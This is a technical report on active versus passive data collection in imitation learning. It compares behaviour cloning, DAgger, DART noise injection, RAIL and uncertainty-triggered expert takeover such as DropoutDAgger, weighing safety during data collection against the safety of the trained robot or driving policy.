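# Active versus passive data collection for safety in imitation learning

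## Imitation learning and the ways of gathering its data

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy an expert, usually a person but sometimes a program. The learner is the policy being trained, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers use the method when showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a formula that rewards it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists autonomous driving, helicopter flight, robot control and game playing among its uses.

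The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. An expert does the task, a recorder stores each situation with the expert's action, and supervised learning fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation. The expert gives no further input, so the policy's later behaviour depends on the situations recorded, and choosing what to record is partly a choice about safety. A developer can record ordinary demonstrations and hope they cover enough, or can estimate where the learner is weak and use the expert's time there. Whether the targeted approach is safer depends on how good the estimate is and how safety is defined.

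Suppose a careful driver records two hours of driving down the middle of a lane, and a neural network learns to steer from the recordings. When the network drives on its own, it makes a small error and the car drifts towards the kerb. The driver never went near the kerb, so the data contain no examples of steering back. The network's output there is little better than a guess, and it may steer the car even closer.

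Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, described this problem in ALVINN, a small network that steered a modified Chevy van from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image. He generated the missing data with software that shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course, and adjusted the steering label to match. About five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour was then enough to train the network. This method requires knowing how the image changes when the van moves, which is easy to work out on a flat road, but such changes are much harder to predict when, for example, a robot hand pushes loose objects around.

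The general name for the problem is covariate shift: the difference between the situations in the training data and those that the learner's own actions lead to. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, split the learner's error accordingly, where "error" means disagreement with the expert's actions:

error on the learner's own situations = error on the expert's situations + covariate shift

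More demonstrations of the same kind reduce a policy's error in the situations the expert encounters, but they may not reduce the covariate shift. Testing on held-out demonstrations measures only the error in the expert's situations, so a driving policy can score well and still leave the road.

### How small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic worst-case bound for behaviour cloning. If a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

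An informal argument gives the same figure. At each step, the learner has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where ε no longer limits its errors, and it may then incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, for a total of up to T. Since the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, the expected loss is at most about T × ε × T, or T²ε.

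Now suppose the error rate ε holds in the situations that the learner's own driving produces, so the guarantee still applies after a mistake. The recovery constant u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert drives from there on. The total extra cost is then at most uTε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that their algorithm DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) reaches roughly this bound, plus a term that does not grow with T, if it runs for enough rounds.

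With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the cloning bound is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, and the DAgger bound is about u × 100 × 0.01 = u. If a driver can correct a drift within a few steps, u is small and the gap between the bounds is large. On a mountain road without a barrier, a single steering error may be impossible to correct, so u can approach 100, which makes the two bounds about equal.

These figures are upper bounds. A hundred steps with a maximum cost of 1 each can never cost more than 100 in total, so the cloning bound rules out nothing for these numbers. Ross and colleagues also quote a sequence-prediction example, due to Kääriäinen, with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. With the same ε and T, it gives about 29 wrong steps out of 100, far below the bound but far above the single mistake expected if errors did not compound. The two bounds are also hard to compare because their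 values of ε may differ. DAgger's ε covers the situations visited by a whole series of policies, including poor early ones, and a simple model may fit that mixture less well than it fits expert driving.

Foster and colleagues later showed that cloning can achieve linear growth in T when trained with the logarithmic loss, a standard objective that penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Their result for deterministic experts requires that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy and that the same policy is used at every step. They also proved that, under those conditions, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot do better without further assumptions. The first condition matters a good deal. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments on tasks where the learner observes only part of the state. Cloning got markedly worse as these tasks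 grew longer, while DAgger deteriorated less. The suggested cause is misspecification, meaning that the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, rather than a shortage of samples.

Cloning can do even worse when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned from expert recordings alone suffers an error exponentially larger in T than its error on the expert's situations, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth in error. So can plain cloning, if the expert's data are sufficiently "spread" over the situations around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield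 Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites the finding as a reason to change how developers gather data. The finding supports gathering wider data, but random disturbances can also widen data, without any estimate of the learner's weakness.

### DAgger step by step

DAgger broadens the training data by letting the learner act while the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions. Ross and colleagues' version works as follows.

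1. The expert drives. A recorder stores each situation with the expert's action, and supervised learning produces a first policy from these pairs.
2. The learner drives for a round. Optionally, a weighted coin decides at each step whether the expert's action or the learner's action reaches the controls, with the expert's share falling from round to round. In the simplest form the expert has full control in the opening round and none afterwards.
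3. The expert labels every situation visited in the round with the action it would have taken. It does so even where the learner's action was the one that reached the controls.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones in a single data set.
5. Supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole set, and the procedure returns to step 2.

At the end the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

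Ross and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering, and each round added one lap of data (about 1,000 data points). They measured falls per lap. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were all very similar and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

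Their second game, Super Mario Bros., shows how the missing data arise. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing right up against one, and Mario often got stuck there. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then labelled those situations and later policies could get free. Mario travelled slightly farther on average when the expert's share of control halved each round (3,030) than when the learner had full control from the second round (2,980). Ross and colleagues suggest this may be because full learner control filled the early data with Mario stuck in one place.

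The algorithm has lasted. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still calls it a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

### Passive and active collection

DAgger collects data in the states the learner visits, but it doesn't estimate where the learner is weak. It chooses at random whether the expert or the learner drives, with the same probabilities at a busy junction as on an empty straight road. From here on, this report calls data collection active if it uses an estimate of where the learner needs data to choose where the expert's data come from, and passive if it uses no such estimate, so DAgger is passive.

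Four common methods differ in their answers to two questions.

| Method | Whose actions determine the situations visited? | Does an estimate of the learner's weakness guide the choice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain demonstrations | The expert's | No |
| Noise injection | The expert's, plus deliberate disturbances | Not moment by moment, though the amount of noise may depend on the learner's average error |
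| Random switching | The expert's and the learner's, by chance | No |
| Uncertainty-triggered takeover | The learner's until a trigger fires, then the expert's | Yes |

Noise injection is hard to classify. DART, the noise-injection method of Laskey and colleagues, uses the learner's errors to set the size and direction of the disturbances but not to choose when to apply them, so it counts as passive here. *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (Cui, Isele and colleagues, 2019) provides an example of fully active collection. Its method, UAIL, computes an uncertainty score as the learner drives and hands control to the human when the score gets too high.

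The term "active" is imprecise because a method can use its estimate of the learner's weaknesses to select any of four things, which affect safety quite differently.

Active data collection can select which states the expert labels. This saves the expert's time and leaves the vehicle's path during that round unchanged. Cui and colleagues describe Zhang and Cho's earlier method, SafeDAgger, as using a separately trained safety policy to predict errors and pick the samples that need labels. *SafeExplorer* (2026) discusses a simpler rule, a form of DAgger that labels only the states where a recovery controller is in charge, whereas the original labels every state visited.

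Active data collection can select who controls the vehicle, as UAIL does. This choice changes where the vehicle goes, so it can directly affect whether the vehicle crashes during collection.

A developer with a large archive of recordings can select which ones to keep. Cui and colleagues also tested this approach, which they called "active filter". They ranked driving recordings by accumulated uncertainty and added the top ones to a starter set. No car moves during selection, so the selection itself cannot cause or prevent an infraction, and any benefit has to appear in the finished policy.

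Finally, the developer can use the estimate to choose where a new demonstration starts. The developer resets a simulator to a situation the learner handles badly, or places a robot in one, and the expert demonstrates from there. The expert acts throughout, but on real hardware the starting position may itself be hazardous.

Real methods mix these ways of gathering data. Laskey and colleagues describe Zhang and Cho's work as a classifier that transfers control to the supervisor, while another paper presents the same method as a way of choosing labels. The difference matters because a developer can't use evidence that filtering an archive improves a policy to judge whether uncertainty-triggered takeovers prevent collisions.

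### Two meanings of safety

An infraction is a recorded breach of a stated safety rule, such as a collision or leaving the lane. Safety during collection is how rarely infractions happen while developers gather the training data. Safety of the learned policy is how rarely the trained policy commits infractions when it acts alone. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, covers both in a single definition of safety as keeping risks within stated limits "during learning and operation". Choosing a collection method requires a separate number for each, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

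Plain demonstrations are an obvious example of data that is safe to collect but produces a poor policy. A careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane commits almost no infractions, but a policy trained on that driving cannot recover when it drifts.

By contrast, DAgger's final policy in the kart game never fell off the track, but gathering its data was risky. From the second round onwards, the learner drove every lap, beginning with a policy trained on a single lap of expert driving. Falls during those rounds were harmless because the game puts the kart back in the middle of the track, but on a road they would be crashes.

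Laskey and colleagues give figures for a similar contrast on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. During training, the policies that DAgger executed earned 80% less reward than the expert, while noise injection reduced the expert's reward by only 5%. Yet they report that, across their simulated walking tasks as a whole, policies trained with noise injection performed only as well as those trained with DAgger. These figures are at best an indirect sign of danger during training, because reward does not count infractions. They do show that two methods can produce similar final policies even when the reward earned during data collection differs greatly.

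Data that might make a policy safer can be dangerous to collect, and this conflict is older than either algorithm. Pomerleau recalled in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that his group's first idea for ALVINN was to have the driver swerve on purpose so that the recordings would contain recoveries. They rejected it because the network would learn the swerves too, unless someone switched learning off each time the driver steered away from the centre. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

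How to weigh safety during collection against the safety of the trained policy depends on the setting. Infractions during collection hurt nobody in a simulator but can injure someone on a real road. They stop when collection stops, whereas a bad policy keeps committing them for as long as it is in use. Uncertainty-triggered takeover is attractive because it might improve both kinds of safety. The learner drives, so the data come from situations its own actions produce, and the expert takes over before the worst of them. This works only if the uncertainty score rises early enough for a person to act on it.

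## Plain demonstrations, random switching and injected noise

Plain demonstrations, random switching and noise injection need no uncertainty score, so they are the obvious baselines that a trigger has to outperform. Each has its own settings, which can make data collection more dangerous or corrupt the labels if chosen poorly.

### Recording plain demonstrations

With plain demonstrations, the developer chooses how many to record and where each one starts. In an experiment from *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018), a robot arm had to push one object clear of a cluster. The cluster's position and angle varied, so the recordings differed even when the expert did the task well every time.

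The learner has no control during collection, so its mistakes first appear when the developer tests the finished policy. That test needs the same precautions that other methods need during collection, such as running at low speed and having a person ready to stop the machine.

### Switching control at random

Random switching lets the learner make some of its mistakes while an expert still shares control. At each step or every few seconds, software picks the expert or the learner at random, with weighted odds as in DAgger, and the expert supplies labels throughout. The developer sets the expert's share of control, how fast that share falls from round to round, and how long each turn lasts. Laskey tried several rates of decline for DAgger on simulated walking robots and got the best results when the expert's share halved each round.

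In those simulations the expert was a program, which outputs the same action whether or not that action takes effect. A person steers by watching what the car does and adjusting. Suppose the software picks at random, ten times a second, whether the person or the learner controls the car, with equal odds. The person's actions then take effect in bursts that average 0.2 seconds, about as long as people take to react to a light, so the person cannot tell which of the car's movements they caused.

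Sharing control can also distort the labels. Suppose a bend needs 4 degrees of steering and the learner wrongly steers straight ahead. With half the control, the driver must steer about 8 degrees to bring the average to 4, and the recorder stores 8 as the correct action. A policy trained on such labels would turn too sharply when it drives alone. Labels matter most when the learner is poor, and that is also when the distortion is worst.

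Longer turns give the driver time to feel the car respond, but they also give the learner more time to make dangerous mistakes. A car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in five seconds. Because the timing is random, the learner's turn may begin just before a junction.

A developer can avoid shared control by letting the learner act and asking the expert for labels afterwards, but people find that hard too. Laskey had ten students train the robot arm in the cluster task. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then 40 more demonstrations in one condition and 40 rounds of labelling in the other. To label, they watched a half-speed video of the robot and marked with a mouse what it should have done. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in about 60% of tests, compared with about 40% for policies trained partly on the labels.

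To find out why, Laskey asked five of the students to do the task by remote control and then label their own runs through the video interface. The labels should have matched their actions, but the correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. Laskey's explanation is that people correct their actions as they see the effects, but a person labelling a video sees no effects and so may not notice when the size of an action is far off.

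This was a small study of labelling from video, so it is only indirect evidence about live switching. But live switching also weakens the link between people's actions and what they see happen, and there is little reason to expect them to cope better with that when they must also keep a car on the road.

### How DART chooses its noise

Noise injection leaves the expert in control at every step. Software adds a random disturbance to the expert's command, the robot drifts a little, and the expert steers it back. The recorder stores the expert's command without the disturbance. Because the disturbances average to zero, the robot responds to the expert's commands as expected on average, which random switching does not ensure.

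The main difficulty is choosing how much noise to add. Too little noise produces hardly any recoveries, and too much may confuse the expert or cause an accident. DART, a 2017 method by Laskey and colleagues, sets the noise to resemble the learner's mistakes.

1. The expert gives a batch of demonstrations, with some starting level of noise or none.
2. Supervised learning fits a policy to them.
3. Software compares the policy's actions with the expert's on demonstrations held back from training, and estimates the size and direction of the errors.
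4. The developer may scale the noise up or down.
5. The expert gives another batch with the new noise, the recordings join the earlier ones, and supervised learning fits a new policy. Steps 3 to 5 can repeat.

The mathematical case for this procedure rests on a bound on covariate shift. Here the shift is the gap between the learner's expected total error on its own trajectories and on the trajectories the noised expert produces. If the error at each step lies between 0 and 1, then over T steps

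covariate shift ≤ T × √(KL / 2)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the learner's trajectories and the noised expert's have the same distribution. The proof starts from the fact that the total error lies between 0 and T. Its average can therefore differ between the two distributions by at most T times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL / 2).

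For a task of 100 steps and a total divergence of 0.02, the bound is 100 × √(0.02/2) = 10. For a total divergence of 2, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because the total error cannot exceed 100. The divergence adds up over the steps, so an average of 0.02 per step is enough to reach a total of 2. The bound is more useful for choosing noise than as a safety guarantee.

To make the divergence small, the noised expert should be likely to take the actions that the trained learner would take. But the developer has to choose the noise before the final learner exists. DART gets round this by using the current learner as a stand-in. For Gaussian noise, the best choice then has a simple formula:

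noise covariance = average of (learner's action − expert's action) × (learner's action − expert's action)ᵀ

The average is over the steps in the expert's demonstrations. The covariance is a table showing how large the errors are in each dimension of the action and which errors tend to occur together. If a learner controls a robot arm's rotation well but its extension badly, DART mostly disturbs the extension. If the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions and disagrees with the expert on 4% of steps, DART replaces 4% of the expert's actions with other actions chosen at random.

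When the action is a single number, such as a steering command, the noise covariance is the mean squared error. If that error is 0.04, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.04 = 0.20.

The learner's error on the expert's situations probably understates the error it will make on its own, especially after only a few demonstrations. DART therefore lets the developer rescale the noise with a number α, a guess at the final learner's total squared error over the whole task:

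scaled covariance = covariance × α / (T × sum of the variances)

Suppose the steering task has 100 steps and the developer expects the final error to be three times the current estimate. Then α is 3 × 100 × 0.04 = 12, the variance rises to 0.12, and the standard deviation becomes √0.12, or about 0.35.

Tripling the variance makes the typical disturbance less than twice as large, but it makes large disturbances far more common. If the noise is drawn independently ten times a second and a car leaves its lane when a disturbance exceeds 1, the car leaves its lane about once in 48 hours of driving with a standard deviation of 0.20, and about 140 times an hour with 0.35. A developer working with real hardware would do well to cap the noise, whatever the value of α. DART's noise also has the same covariance everywhere, so it disturbs the steering as much beside a parked lorry as on an empty road.

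Laskey and colleagues also prove that Gaussian noise always lowers the divergence compared with behaviour cloning when the learner makes any errors. However, the proof doesn't show how far the covariate shift falls, because it only compares a finite divergence with an infinite one. Without noise, a deterministic expert has no chance of taking any action but its own, so a single disagreement makes the divergence infinite. Noise makes it finite by giving every action some probability. The proof also assumes that the expert behaves the same with and without noise, which they admit may not hold for people.

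### What happened when DART was tested

The first tests used four simulated walking robots (Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid), with a trained neural network as the expert. Laskey and colleagues compared the reward each final policy earned over 500 steps. DART matched DAgger on all four robots, while behaviour cloning earned less on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART used about a third of DAgger's computing time because it retrained the policy less often. The 5% loss of reward during collection mentioned earlier comes from the Humanoid test.

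They also tried isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every direction, without adjusting its level to the learner. It performed badly and led to unsafe policies. A further test in the paper's appendix suggests that the problem was the amount of noise rather than its shape. The experimenters drew noise covariances at random and varied their total variance. With a total of 0.5, randomly shaped noise did about as well as DART. The isotropic noise had a variance of 1 in each dimension of the action, which makes a total of 17 on Humanoid, 34 times as much. DART's advantage may be that it finds a reasonable amount of noise without trial and error.

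Two results in Laskey's thesis are less favourable to DART. When every method received the same number of labelled examples, instead of the same number of demonstrations, the expert's reward under DART fell by up to 25% in some tasks, such as Half-Cheetah. Laskey suggests that DART had too little data to estimate the noise and set it too high. And when the learner was a linear model, DAgger beat DART in every task. The neural-network learners in the main tests had the same architecture as the expert, so they could in principle copy it exactly. Because a linear learner can't do this, it ends up in situations far from the expert's path, where DART collects little data.

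Reward can be a misleading proxy for infractions. A robot that walks 5% more slowly and never falls loses 5% of its reward. A robot that falls at the very start of one run in twenty, earns nothing for that run and walks perfectly in the rest loses the same amount on average, even though its falls could injure someone standing nearby.

In a second test, a Toyota robot had to push groceries aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people with robotics experience each gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more under each of three conditions, so every policy learned from 40 demonstrations. Laskey and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the robot could see the bottle and had cleared a path to it.

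| Condition for the last 30 demonstrations | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| No noise (behaviour cloning) | 49% |
| Noise at three times the estimated variance | 79% |
| Noise at six times the estimated variance | 72% |

The person judging success did not know which policy was running. Laskey et al. also checked that the conditions produced similar amounts of data and similar errors on held-out demonstrations, which suggests the improvement came from less covariate shift and not from better recordings. They think the higher noise level may have been too much for the people, although four people are too few to tell 72% from 79% with any confidence. They did not report how often the robot crushed or knocked over the groceries during collection.

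In a heavy vehicle such as a car, independent disturbances many times a second largely cancel out, so they may produce little drift to recover from. Laskey mentions that Codevilla and colleagues used correlated noise to train a simulated self-driving car. The 2019 driving experiment by Cui and colleagues included a simplified noise condition.

### Why noise can prevent exponential error

The theory of noise injection has become much stronger since 2017. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* builds on the finding by Simchowitz and colleagues that a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of a task. In the hardest cases, the system is unstable when left alone and the expert constantly corrects it, as a cyclist does with a bicycle. For some systems of this kind, no learning algorithm can avoid exponential growth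 if it is trained only on ordinary expert recordings.

For example, let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane and u the steering correction, and suppose the next distance is 1.5x + u. Without steering, any displacement grows by half at each step. The expert always chooses u = −x, which halves the displacement. If the expert always starts in the centre, the car stays there, so every recording shows x = 0 and u = 0. A learner that never steers fits these recordings perfectly. But if the car is then displaced by 0.01, twelve steps later it is 0.01 × 1.5¹² ≈ 1.3 from the centre. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would all contain the same point.

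If a disturbance makes the car drift to x = 0.1, the expert responds with u = −0.1, and the learner can learn to steer against the drift. The plain recordings determine the expert's action on the path but not its slope, which is how the action changes as the car moves off the path.

Noise is a good way to reveal this slope because it affects the car through its actions, as the learner's mistakes do. Random disturbances push the car furthest in the directions where it is most sensitive to the controls, which are also the directions where mistakes grow fastest. The data therefore accumulate where the learner most needs them, without anyone having estimated where that is. Errors tend to stay small in the directions that get hardly any data.

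The procedure that *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* analyses is simpler than DART. The expert gives some demonstrations without noise and the rest with noise of a fixed, limited size. The learner trains once on the whole set. When half the demonstrations are clean, the main theorem gives

squared distance from the expert's trajectory ≤ constant × T / σ² × squared error on the training mixture

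where both quantities are totals over the task and σ is the size of the noise. The dependence on T is now linear. Larger noise improves the bound up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system is.

Clean runs matter in the mixture as well as noised ones because, in a nonlinear system, disturbances that average to zero can still shift the average path. A learner trained only on noised runs may therefore miss details of the expert's normal path, however much data it has. The labels must also be the expert's intended actions. On Half-Cheetah, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic at a noise level where training on the intended ones improved performance.

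The theorem assumes that the system responds smoothly and without randomness, that the learner's policy is smooth, and that the expert recovers from small disturbances and chooses each action from the current situation alone. The response is not smooth when a car touches a kerb or a robot hand drops a cup, and infractions tend to happen at such moments. Equal noise in all directions may also be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots, according to the paper.

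If the assumptions hold, a developer can avoid exponential error with one round of noised demonstrations, without measuring the learner's weaknesses, which weakens the case for active collection. In the paper's simulations, plain random noise did about as well as DAgger and DART on Half-Cheetah and sometimes better on Humanoid. But an active method might still reach the same performance with fewer demonstrations or fewer accidents, and the paper leaves the added value of repeated interaction for future work.

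### A mixed result on furniture assembly

The August 2026 paper *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* tested the same procedure on a simulated robot that screws a leg onto a table. The paper mainly studies how many actions a policy should execute before observing the scene again. Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions and execute several of them without new observations. If they do so mainly to limit compounding errors, noise injection should make frequent observation more attractive.

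The experimenters varied the noise over a sixteenfold range and the share of clean demonstrations from 60% to 90%. They used less noise where the task needed precision. Moderate settings raised the success rate both for policies that took a new observation at every step and for policies that carried out 8 to 15 actions between observations, while poor settings lowered it. The results showed no clear shift towards observing more often.

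The experimenters do not regard this as a clean test, for good reasons. Their scripted expert had a hidden memory, which breaks an assumption of the theory. A disturbance could push the robot back to an earlier stage while the script carried on with the next one, so similar situations got different labels. This would favour policies that commit to long sequences of actions. However, the later actions in each recorded sequence responded to disturbances that the learner would not experience, which hurts long sequences most. The experimenters also had to hide the robot's velocity and earlier camera frames from the learner, because these would have revealed the noise.

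The result still matters in practice, because noise helped at some settings and did harm at others. A developer working with a real robot would have to collect extra demonstrations to find a setting that helps.

### When plain demonstrations are enough

Foster and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about plain demonstrations in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, largely because they count errors differently. Until its first wrong action, a learner meets the same situations the expert would have met, so covariate shift cannot yet have done any harm. Let δ be the share of complete tasks in which the learner makes at least one wrong action. Each such task adds at most T to the cost, so the expected extra cost is at most Tδ. For δ = 0.05 and T = 100, this bound is 5.

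The older T²ε bound starts from a per-step error rate, which allows δ to be as large as Tε. Foster and colleagues instead measure how well the policy fits whole recordings. Under their conditions, described earlier, more recordings reduce δ and longer tasks do not raise it. If the expert commits no infractions, the learner can commit one only after a wrong action, so the share of tasks with an infraction cannot exceed δ.

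The argument works well when the learner picks from a list, such as "change lane" or "stay", but not when it chooses a steering angle. A learner that chooses 3.01 degrees where the expert chose 3.00 has departed from the expert's action, so δ is 1 and the bound is T, which is useless. In continuous control the learner is always slightly wrong, and the outcome depends on whether the system shrinks small errors or magnifies them. This is why *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* calls the setting of Foster and colleagues ill-suited to continuous control. The two results don't contradict each other, and most driving and robotics tasks are closer to the continuous setting.

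Even there, plain demonstrations can suffice if the system is stable by itself. Many robot arms have a fast built-in controller that moves the hand to the position the policy outputs and holds it there. The same paper proves that a policy can then avoid compounding errors without any change to the data, provided it executes long enough sequences of actions between observations. On Half-Cheetah, which has no such controller, the same method failed badly.

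A flexible learner with plenty of data also needs recoveries less. Laskey compared plain demonstrations with DAgger on 100 small grid worlds, where random slips in the robot's movement spread the expert's data over many squares. With a linear model, DAgger did clearly better. With deep decision trees, which could represent the expert's policy, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. Laskey stresses that the task was easy enough that all the necessary data could be gathered, which is rarely possible for driving on a road.

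Experiments on the table leg support the same conclusion. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* found that compounding errors had a marked effect with 100 demonstrations from an expert without hidden memory, but much less with 200 or more. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden memory, policies given 12 to 20 past frames succeeded 93.2% of the time, against 90.6% for the best policy given two. Many of the remaining failures of short-memory policies occurred because they lacked information about what the robot had already done. For example, the robot repeatedly lined up the leg without inserting it. Corrections collected from the learner's own failures did not fix this, and neither random switching nor noise would supply the missing memory.

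A developer can test whether the learner needs more recoveries by measuring its disagreement with the expert both on the expert's situations and on its own. Laskey and colleagues did this in simulation and found that the gap between the two errors shrank faster under DART and DAgger than under behaviour cloning. If the two errors are already close, more recoveries will add little, and plain demonstrations are the safer way to gather whatever data the learner still needs. However, measuring error on the learner's own situations requires the learner to act, so on real hardware the test carries some of the risk that plain demonstrations avoid.

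## Measuring the learner's uncertainty and setting the threshold

Random switching and noise injection take up the expert's time even where the learner can already act correctly. An active method needs a score that is high where the learner lacks data, and a threshold above which the expert answers a question or takes control.

### Why choosing the questions can save labels

Suppose a learner must find the distance from an obstacle at which an expert starts to brake, and the answer lies between 0 and 100 metres. If it sees the expert's choice at randomly picked distances, it needs roughly 1,000 examples to locate the braking point to within 10 centimetres. If it can choose the distances, it can ask what the expert does at 50 metres, then at 25 or 75, and halve the remaining range each time, reaching the same precision in ten questions.

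To reach an error rate of ε, a passive learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, while an active learner on a favourable problem needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). No active algorithm beats passive learning on every problem.

In *Active Imitation Learning*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) asked whether active learning can also reduce the number of expert labels needed for imitation. Ordinary active learning assumes that unlabelled examples from the relevant situations are available without asking the expert. In imitation, those are the situations the expert would reach, and the learner can reach them only by asking the expert for an action at every step, which uses up the labels the method was meant to save. Choosing questions from all conceivable situations also fails. For example, a learner that asks wherever it is unsure how to balance a bicycle will ask about bicycles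 that are already falling, when no action can prevent the crash.

Their solution, an algorithm called RAIL, takes its questions from the learner's own simulated behaviour.

1. A simulator runs the current policy, which can be arbitrary at first, and lists the situations it reaches.
2. An ordinary active-learning algorithm picks some of these situations, and the expert labels them.
3. The algorithm fits a new policy to the answers, and the procedure repeats for T rounds, where T is the number of steps in the task.

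Every policy starts from the same situations as the expert, so after one round the learner should match the expert's first action. Its second situation is then usually one the expert would have reached, so the next round can teach the second action, and so on. If each round has an error rate of ε, the chance that the learner has departed from the expert grows by at most Tε per round, so it is at most T²ε after T rounds. A departure can add at most T to the loss, so the total loss is at most T³ε.

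That bound is a factor of T worse than the one for behaviour cloning, so RAIL needs a smaller ε to guarantee the same result. In favourable problems, a smaller ε requires few extra labels. To keep the total loss below 1 in a task of T = 100 steps, ignoring constants, passive learning needs about T³ = 1,000,000 labels and RAIL needs about T × log(T³) ≈ 1,400. In the worst case, where choosing the questions doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, RAIL needs about T⁴, or 100 million. A variant that trains a separate policy for each time step avoids the extra factor of T, but it is impractical for long tasks.

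So the theory shows that active imitation can need far fewer labels, but not that it always does. The main result also assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and that the expert can give the right action for a single situation picked out of a run. Laskey's students labelled their own robot runs inconsistently, which suggests that people find this last task hard. RAIL's poor early policies run only in a simulator, so the proof covers only the number of labels, not how many infractions a real vehicle would commit during collection.

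### Dropout and ensembles

In the braking example, the learner can list exactly which answers remain possible. A neural network provides no such list, so active methods have to approximate it. They are meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the data themselves, as when an expert sometimes passes a parked lorry early and sometimes late, and more recordings do not remove it.

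One common estimate uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch off random units after training. Running the same camera image through the network 20 times, for example, with different units switched off each time, produces 20 steering angles. Under certain approximations, these are the predictions of networks sampled from those that are plausible given the training data. The data probably determine the steering angle for that image if the 20 predictions are close together, and probably do not if they vary widely.

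An ensemble gets its samples by training several networks separately and comparing their outputs. Where data is plentiful, training pushes all the networks towards the same action, but elsewhere nothing forces them to agree. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training, whereas dropout trains only one network but has to run it many times. Cui and colleagues processed only about 3 frames a second with 20 dropout passes, although they were also running the driving simulator on the same machine.

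The spread of the steering angles depends on the developer's settings as well as on the data. With a dropout rate of zero, all 20 angles are identical, even for an image unlike anything in the training set. A spread of 0.1 can therefore reflect different levels of uncertainty in different networks, and a threshold tuned for one network may be useless for another.

The scatter can also include aleatoric uncertainty. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) points out that networks may disagree in well-covered situations because several actions are valid there. A trigger that responds to disagreement would keep asking the expert what to do about the parked lorry, even though more labels would not resolve the disagreement.

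### DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger

The simplest safety rule compares the learner's action with the expert's and lets the learner act if the two are close enough. SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict the result of that comparison. A single distance limit is too strict in some places or too loose in others, because the same steering error may be harmless on an empty road and disastrous beside a wall.

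*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) added the spread of the learner's actions to the rule for choosing who acts. At each step, the expert proposes an action and the learner's network produces N dropout samples. The learner executes the average of its samples only if at least a fraction p of them lie within a distance τ of the expert's action. Otherwise, the expert acts.

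Suppose the expert steers straight ahead, at 0, and half of the learner's samples are at −0.5 and half at +0.5. Their average equals the expert's action, so the simple distance rule lets the learner act. But none of the samples is within τ = 0.3 of the expert's action, so DropoutDAgger gives control to the expert.

Menda and colleagues tested the rule on Half-Cheetah, with τ = 0.3 and p = 0.6, and on a simulated car that uses laser range readings to find the exit from a room. They measured safety as the average reward earned while expert and learner shared control. On Half-Cheetah, DropoutDAgger kept this reward at the expert's level, even when they added noise to the learner's observations, and its learner improved about as fast as the others. Ordinary DAgger and the simple distance rule lost reward during collection. With the car, the distance rule was as safe as DropoutDAgger but learned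 more slowly.

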